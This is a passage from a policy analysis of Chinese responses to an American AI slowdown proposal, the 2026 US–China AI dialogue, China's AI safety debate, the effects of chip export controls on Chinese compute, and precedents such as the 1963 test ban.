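The speakers risk nothing by making statements like these. Global Times chooses experts who suit its line, and a ministry spokesman will defend China against a foreign executive whatever the leadership privately thinks of his plan. The statements are still useful because they show what the speakers chose to complain about.

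### Pacing and chip controls in one essay

Besides calling for a slowdown, Amodei had asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He wrote that America's lead would widen significantly over the next three to five years if the government did this well. The table sorts the public reactions by whether they concern the slowdown or these restrictions.

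| Speaker | Complaint | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Fearmongering, confrontation, vicious competition | Unclear: could be the warnings, the restrictions or both |
| Global Times editors | Containment under the name of AI security | Restrictions |
| Xiang Ligang | Wants China's help while holding China back | Restrictions and the wider American lead |
| Xiao Qian | Protects Anthropic from Chinese competitors | Limits on access to American models |
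| Liu Shaoshan | Companies profit from making AI look dangerous | The warnings that justify a slowdown |

None of them objected to American companies slowing themselves down. Liu came closest, since a slowdown makes little sense if companies exaggerate the danger, but he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. In his discussion with Leicht, a fellow Carnegie researcher, Scott Singer said Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down. He attributed this partly to fierce opposition to American containment and did not expect the rejection to be permanent. Guo, however, took no position in his quoted answer on whether anyone should slow down.

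This pattern fits Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a rival has less reason to fear a step it can recognise as defensive. It could also reflect self-interest, because a follower gains ground when the leader slows, which gave Chinese officials good reason to say nothing against that half of the plan. An offer to slow down alongside the Americans would have been much stronger evidence that pacing itself is acceptable to them, but nobody in Beijing made one.

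Taking the chip controls out of the essay might not have removed the objection, because the slowdown in Amodei's third step also reaches Chinese companies. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A global slowdown that froze the present ranking, which Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse, would be such a measure. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American wish to widen the gap as the main problem in the competition.

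Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting access to frontier compute. Amodei's essay makes the question harder to answer, because he stated openly that the restrictions were meant to enlarge the American lead.

The distinction between the two halves matters for the design of a regime. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, exclusion without denial does harm only as far as it raises enmity. If Beijing's hostility comes mainly from denial, a pact that only limits its own members might raise enmity very little and so do little harm. The September reactions tentatively suggest that the hostility comes mainly from denial, but they cannot establish it, because everyone who reacted had read both halves together.

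### The talks that followed

Washington and Beijing had discussed AI before the essay appeared. Lim and Kok recount that Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing in May 2026, discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described this round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, where Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on their country's AI.

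After the Washington summit, the American and Chinese governments published nearly identical statements of the outcome, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Under both, the governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text, which uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI, and in November in the Chinese text.

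Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two sides to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. He wanted named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and agreed emergency procedures. Earlier direct lines give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that companies had no part in the arrangement and expected it to have little effect on the competition.

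The critics argue that a plan Beijing sees as containment strengthens the opponents of talks. In this case the plan appeared, state media called it containment, and within two weeks China agreed to new talks, which on its face is evidence against the critics' argument.

But Beijing was negotiating with Trump, who had rejected the slowdown. He told the United Nations that week that his country refused any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too. The American government had no safety regime to exclude China from. The episode therefore shows that an essay by a company's chief executive does not spoil talks between governments, but a treaty signed by the White House and a dozen allies would be a different provocation.

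China also had reasons to join the dialogue that had little to do with safety. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which also cover tariffs and rare earths, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the visit. If Beijing hopes to bargain for chips, it has a strong reason to keep taking part.

### What became of the November round

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up concrete issues in the next round, in November. The post listed three: a common way of grading risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a government fails to report; and a wider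 framework in which more countries have a say.

A safety regime would have to settle the first two matters anyway. The post argued that without incident reports, nobody builds up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. Western safety researchers make a similar argument, and this post came from an outlet that speaks for the state on trade and foreign policy.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

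On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the American Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The summit went ahead, and Xi called on both countries to strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent described a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further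 agreement on minimum guardrails, but gives no terms, and neither official account supports it.

It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue. The accounts of the summit do not mention one, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as scheduled for that month. The article, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a subject Bessent had expected to discuss in Shenzhen. The two governments have published no joint standard, list of reportable incidents or procedure for the channel.

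The November chip rules are better evidence than Amodei's essay of how Beijing responds to provocation, because the American government issued them. Beijing neither cancelled the meeting nor withdrew from the dialogue. Still, China was hosting that week's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and wanted an extension of the trade truce, so it had reasons unconnected with AI not to walk out. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unchanged. The chip restrictions may be one reason the talks have produced so little.

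### Containment, and institutions of China's own

Chinese leaders used the word "containment" well before anyone proposed an allied AI safety regime. On 6 March 2023, five months after the first large American chip controls, Xi told members of China's main political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. The remark drew wide notice because Chinese leaders usually don't name the United States in such complaints. That week he also told delegates from Jiangsu province that China had to become self-reliant in science and technology.

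He was talking about the whole relationship, not just AI. An allied pact would therefore confirm what China's leaders already believe. Defenders of the pact can argue that this limits how much it could add to the existing grievance. Critics can answer that people who already expect containment will read an ambiguous pact as containment.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles on how countries should regulate AI. The initiative declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It also called for AI to remain always under human control. Xi announced it a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, but such a text takes months to prepare,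 so it was not a reaction to that particular decision.

Two weeks later, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the closest precedent on record for including China in an AI safety regime. The British government invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and a Chinese vice-minister attended. China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI together with the United States and the European Union. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, although Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, joined American and European developers in making voluntary safety commitments.

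When invited, China signed some texts but not others. The invitations did not slow Chinese or American companies, since the Bletchley declaration imposed no limits on anyone. It is still unknown what China would do if the allies invited it into a regime with real limits.

The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, is the closest real example of an allied safety body without China. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 to share methods. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. China was absent, but at the time it had no single institute that could have joined.

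In February 2025, around the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. China responded to the institutes' network with a body suited to talking with it, and nobody in Beijing announced a faster development programme. This response was mild, but so was the exclusion, because the network only compared testing methods and threatened no Chinese interest.

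China's larger project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, competes more directly. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reports. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The argument that safety rules are a pretext for denying countries technology also has support outside China, from governments that have no frontier AI companies and worry about access.

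The organisation doesn't fit either account of the dispute well. It doesn't slow Chinese AI or make Chinese companies train stronger models sooner, but it may speed the spread of Chinese AI abroad by giving Chinese open-source models diplomatic support. Like Pax Silica, it competes for members, and Kazakhstan's membership of both showed that the two blocs were recruiting the same countries.

On this record, the best-documented Chinese response to being left out is building rival institutions, and the least documented is faster AI development, partly because founding an organisation is public while a company's decision to spend more on training is usually private. If the allies did form a safety regime without China, Beijing would most likely respond first by denouncing it, recruiting more countries to its own organisation and continuing to talk to Washington wherever it had something to gain.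 Chinese companies could still speed up their work in the meantime, as the critics predict.

### The debate inside China

In official documents, the Chinese government calls for both speed and safety. The standard phrase is that the country must coordinate "development and security". The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, means both safety from accidents and security against enemies, so an official can use the same sentence to support tests for runaway models, censorship or Chinese-made chips.

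In 2017, before the American controls, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He called for a nationwide effort to master advanced chips and basic software, and for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

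Company leaders make the strongest case for speed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was aiming at artificial general intelligence and that its problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He wanted China to contribute original research rather than follow others' work.

The best-known Chinese advocates of restraint are senior scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, joined Western colleagues in a 2024 *Science* article urging governments to prepare for extreme risks from AI. Both also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They have standing in Beijing, but they do not run the AI companies or set budgets.

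Some officials talk in similar terms. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot safely accelerate without working brakes. Shortly before the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings, the head of the Ministry of State Security called in an article for China to speed up work on its system for preventing AI security risks. According to the Guardian, he saw a threat to Communist Party rule. That fear gives the security service a motive to control AI even if it does not share Amodei's worries about rogue agents. This motive is probably a more reliable source of restraint than foreign persuasion, though it may restrict speech and organisation more than the capabilities of models.

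The critics' argument depends on its second step, that American pressure has helped the advocates of speed. Two decisions seem at first to support this. In April 2023 Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI that would have made companies responsible for the truth of what their models produced. The final version in July required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted research that does not provide services to the public. The State Council also dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative plan for 2025, after listing it in the two previous years.

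Both decisions favoured developers and came after American chip controls, but they also have domestic explanations. In 2023 China's economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic, and Chinese companies were rushing to build rivals to ChatGPT. By 2025 DeepSeek's success had shown officials what a lightly regulated company could do. No Chinese official has publicly cited exclusion from a Western safety body as a reason for either decision.

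Over the same period, official language on AI safety became more detailed, and regulators continued to require companies to register public chatbots and test them for forbidden content. American pressure visibly strengthened the case for self-reliance, most of all in chips. There is no comparable public evidence that it weakened the case for safety rules, though such evidence might exist in private, since the Politburo doesn't publish its arguments.

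Leicht and Singer point to another possible cause of change in Beijing's position. Singer expects it may shift as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In that case, an allied regime could influence China more by sharing evidence of such risks than by choosing which countries to admit.

### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

All of this matters more if China's leaders have not yet decided whether to race, because excluding China can do little to speed up a race they have already joined.

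Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race. They see three dangers in an American attempt to build superintelligence first. China might overtake the United States. Fears of a shifting balance of power might lead to war, particularly if either side came to think that AI could disarm its nuclear forces. The competitors might also lose control of their AI systems. The paper therefore recommends that Washington improve AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

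Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had similarly argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American politicians and executives spoke of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part, and that such talk could cause one.

Official documents largely support the view that Beijing does not expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage within a few years. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to put AI to use in industry, health care, public services and consumer products. The plan set a target of over 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030, but no date for superintelligence. A government that thought a decisive advantage was near would be unlikely to measure its progress by adoption rates.

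The strongest contrary evidence comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. In his three-stage roadmap, models first learn from people, then act on people's behalf, and finally improve themselves until they surpass people. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more.

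Wu's plan matters even though he has products to sell and doesn't speak for the state. In the United States, companies set out for superintelligence first, and the government followed with encouragement and contracts. A Chinese race could begin the same way, without a decision by the Politburo. The last stage of Wu's roadmap is recursive self-improvement, the same prospect that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. But Wu presented the plan three months before the launch of Pax Silica and a year before Amodei's essay, so allied exclusion from a safety regime did not cause it. Competition with American and other Chinese companies is enough to explain it.

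The evidence on both sides is also getting old. The "AI Plus" plan and Wu's speech predate the recursive self-improvement of summer 2026. Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was far off in 2025 may not think so now.

If anything pushes Beijing into a race, it may be American rhetoric more than exclusion from a safety body. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. Beijing can infer from such statements that the winner's advantage is enormous, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a larger winner's advantage makes a follower less willing to pause. A pact that excluded China but came with a credible promise not to seek dominance might provoke Beijing less than an open pact whose sponsors kept talking about victory.

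Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. This makes it hard for Beijing to tell whether American companies have slowed down, and for Washington to tell whether China has begun to race. The clearest sign that it had would be a state project that moved most of the country's advanced chips from commercial services to training one system. The official plans described here do not set up such a project.

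## Whether chip export controls sped up China's AI effort

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the closest thing to a real test of how Beijing reacts when a US-led group denies it something. They have been in force for four years, and allies have joined some of them. They did not come with a safety regime, so they are better evidence of how China reacts to being denied technology than of how it would react to being left out of such a regime.

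People who argue about the results of the controls often fail to separate China's effort (the money and work it puts in), its capacity (the compute its companies can make, buy or rent) and the quality of its models. The controls could have raised one of these and lowered another.

### From the first ban to the H200 deal

In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It also restricted many tools for making advanced chips. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Netherlands had already blocked their sale to China at the urging of the first Trump administration. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted other tools, though *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, says both joined unwillingly. A bill now before the Senate would compel them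 to match American rules, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times:

- October 2023: new thresholds caught the slightly weakened chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first rules.
- December 2024: the department restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and blacklisted many more Chinese chip companies.
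- January 2025: the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: Washington halted sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia made for China, and reversed itself three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- December 2025: Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The government collects 25% through a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

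The H200 deal has barely worked. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

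On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that would buy roughly 100,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

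The same month, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule on overseas data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China. The limit is roughly 750 H200s' worth, which is tiny by frontier AI standards. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

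### Effort

China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. The state set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund in 2014, and a year later it published Made in China 2025, a plan to replace imports in advanced industries. Evidence that the controls sped up this effort would therefore have to show a change in the trend, not just a large chip budget today.

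The Big Fund offers a crude way to look for an acceleration. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached about 300 billion, so the actual total was some 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, above trend. That is a modest acceleration, and three data points are weak evidence. The fund is also only one source of money, alongside local governments, state banks and the companies' own budgets. And 2019 is not a clean baseline, because Washington had by then blacklisted Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and that year's figure may already include some of the reaction to American pressure.

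Purchasing changed much more. Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In 2025 it had 55% and Chinese suppliers had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The controls explain part of this shift, since Chinese companies could not buy the better product, but Beijing was also pressing data centres to use domestic chips.

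Once Washington relented, it became clearer how much of the switch was Beijing's own choice. China had refused some H20 imports in 2025, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this was almost certainly a ploy to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing restricted that too. If Beijing had only been bargaining, it would probably have let the H200s in. The restriction makes more sense as a way to protect Huawei and its suppliers, though it leaves Chinese AI companies with less compute than they want now.

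China is working harder on chips, but not on every part of AI. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027, with Chinese spending roughly flat, mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips for their data centres. Alibaba's promise to go beyond its 380 billion yuan plan suggests that this forecast of Chinese spending was too low. The 15th Five-Year Plan, like the "AI Plus" plan, leans towards adoption. In *China's AI Strategy*, Balavadze (2026) interprets the Five-Year Plan as an attempt to make AI as common as electricity by 2030, with the state leading the construction of data centres. This kind of spending adds to China's AI effort without necessarily speeding up work at the frontier.

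### Capacity

A country can make up for weak chips by using more of them, up to a point. Analysts therefore multiply each chip's performance by the number produced, as McGuire explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

The most quoted result appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the figures to an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, and they match McGuire's, which combine the published performance of each company's planned chips with assumptions about production. Although Anthropic wants tighter controls, it quoted the figures from his deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, with half as many chips, Huawei reaches less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

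Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar figure by a different method. It worked out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each available source, and arrived at 1.5 million for 2026:

- 750,000 with ordinary, slower memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 with Korean HBM from old stockpiles or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM.

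About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It converted both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same processing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

| Estimate | What it compares | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | Huawei with Nvidia | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
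| McGuire, median case | Huawei with Nvidia | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei with Nvidia | Under 4%, 6% at the extreme | About 1% through 2028 with only Chinese-made HBM |
| IFP | Huawei with all American production | 1% to 2% | Not given |
| Perry World House | Huawei's newest chip with its American competitors | Under 1% | Not given |

Feith's work for the Hudson Institute includes the IFP estimate, and the last row comes from Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. These figures are lower mainly because they count Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side, or only part of Huawei's range on the Chinese side.

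Huawei has nevertheless done better than most people expected. McGuire's generous case assumed that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many and expects its output to almost double in 2026. But Huawei is still losing ground because Nvidia is also expanding and its chips are improving faster. On paper, Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

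Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese factories expand, with Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falling from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The processors themselves then become the main limit. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia, and it can't catch up this decade without the most advanced lithography machines. The controls on chipmaking tools, which need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, may therefore matter more in the long run than the better-known controls on chips. *Escape Velocity*, from the market-research firm Futurum, is more optimistic about China and puts its HBM "one cycle, not one decade" behind. But that claim is about the memory's quality, and Epoch AI's forecast depends more on quantity.

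Huawei's output is only part of what China can use. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and IDC's total of 1.65 million for all Chinese companies in 2025 suggests they shipped about as many as Huawei, though probably weaker ones. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China that year, but the best it could legally sell there was the H20. If all of those cards were H20s, they had the processing power of fewer than 370,000 H200s. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad and smuggle chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington closed such gaps in its controls, a much smaller lead than it has in chip production.

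### Models

There is no good measure of how good Chinese models were when the first export controls began, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because few people were comparing American and Chinese chatbots then. Since then, Chinese companies have built models close to the best American ones. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more and stressed that the estimate was uncertain.

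A roughly 25-fold advantage in chip output has produced a lead of only months. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation of American models. The essay in The Cairo Review treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released around the turn of 2025, as proof that the controls had not stopped Chinese progress. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the first version of the rules allowed and the second banned, so the model is weak evidence of how well Chinese developers can do with domestic chips.

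DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip at the time had 60% of the H100's performance. The company has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate, because they want access to those chips, but they would be unlikely to say this if Huawei's chips were nearly as good.

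### More effort, less capacity

The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls backfired. It says they drove Huawei to rebuild China's whole chip supply chain, cost American and allied suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars that would have paid for research, and led China to retaliate with limits on rare earths and other critical minerals. It adds that the controls blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can work worldwide without China.

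The last charge is too strong. China attended the Bletchley Park summit a year after the first controls and two weeks after the second round, and it is now holding talks on AI with Washington. But the essay is persuasive about where the policy came from. AI safety researchers had argued that governments could restrict compute to prevent misuse by anyone, and in 2021 and 2022 American officials narrowed that idea to China. Beijing has therefore already seen an idea from AI safety become a policy of denying it chips.

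Defenders of the controls point to capacity. In Senate testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security said the question was where the United States would be without the controls (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic also disputes that the controls backfired. It notes that the Big Fund and Made in China 2025 came years earlier, and it sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge the American lead. Those programs show that China's effort predated the controls, but the controls may still have increased it.

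Both sides can be right. Suppose Huawei would make no AI chips without the controls, which is more than any critic claims. The controls would then have added 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply in 2026. Before the controls, by McGuire's account, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies were still buying a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would receive 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year, and a tenth would give them 2.3 million. The controls could have increased China's compute only if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Doubling Huawei's figure to allow for other Chinese chipmakers raises that threshold to 8%.

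The controls almost certainly have not left China with more compute in 2026, even if they did provoke a large effort. Beijing has also made the shortfall worse. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, their processing power equals about two thirds of what Huawei will produce all year.

The controls could still backfire later. Huawei is gaining revenue and experience from customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Its main hope of escaping SMIC's limits is to stack layers of processor circuits, and the first AI chip made that way is due in 2030. If the contest over frontier AI is still open in the 2030s, the controls may have built up a strong competitor. They look much better to someone who, like Anthropic, expects the decisive years to come before 2030.

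### The missing comparison

ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for AI chips weeks after the first export controls, so Chinese demand would have risen sharply anyway. McGuire and Epoch AI forecast what Huawei will make under the controls, but neither estimates what it would have made without them.

A better study would use the differences in when the rules hit each product. For example, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, but not the ordinary memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, also produces. If CXMT's investment in HBM then jumped relative to its investment in ordinary memory, that would be decent evidence that the restriction prompted the extra investment. According to Epoch AI, CXMT is expanding its HBM output during 2026, which is consistent with that explanation, but CXMT might have already been planning the expansion.

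The H200 decision is another partial test because it eased a restriction, and in the spiral model a concession should calm the other side. China restricted imports of the chip and continued its push for self-reliance. That could mean the push never depended much on the controls, as defenders of the controls believe. It could also mean that four years of sudden rule changes have convinced Beijing that American supply is unreliable, and that one offer can't undo this, especially when it covered an older chip and Washington could withdraw it at any time. On the second reading, the controls increased China's effort, and lifting them would not bring it back down.

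### From chips to a safety regime

The best-supported finding is that China puts more work into making a product itself once others refuse to sell it. A safety pact that only limited its members' own AI would not cut Chinese companies off from suppliers or give Huawei new customers, so it would lack the main mechanism in the chip case. It might still frighten Beijing into spending more on frontier models, but the chip case offers almost no evidence about that.

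A regime that included chip denial, such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, might provoke China little more than the existing controls do, but it might also add little to the lead. The gap that matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model is in the ability to build powerful AI, and the controls have helped far less there than the chip figures suggest.

The H200 episode also casts doubt on the incentive in Belfield's plan, which offers China looser chip restrictions if it accepts international safeguards. Beijing has just turned away most of the American chips it could have had without accepting safeguards. It might value Nvidia's newest processors more than the H200, which is two generations old. It would probably value lithography machines most, since they would strengthen China's own chip industry, but the allies would be least willing to give those up.

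## What happened when earlier regimes left out a major power

Besides the chip controls, governments have made other rules for risky or prized technologies while China stood outside. In 1963 three nuclear powers banned most nuclear tests. In 2011 the US Congress stopped NASA from working with China. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began without China, which joined later.

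The questions for each case are whether China's programme was under way before the regime, how China described the regime, whether the programme's pace changed afterwards, and what, if anything, brought China in.

### The 1963 test ban and China's bomb

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the three governments first tried to ban all tests, but could not agree on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on Soviet soil.

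Any state could sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, so China was not formally excluded. But the treaty allowed only underground tests, which cost more, and China had not yet tested a bomb. China was bound to refuse these terms, which were negotiated by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain after they had built their own arsenals.

Kennedy wanted to calm public alarm about radioactive fallout and stop more countries, especially China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to Burr and Montford, his advisers hoped a test ban treaty would curb the Chinese project or at least isolate Beijing, and they considered joint military action with Moscow if China carried on. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban, with options ranging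 from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. At a White House meeting in June 1963, the head of the American arms control agency said that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, takes this to mean a bombing.

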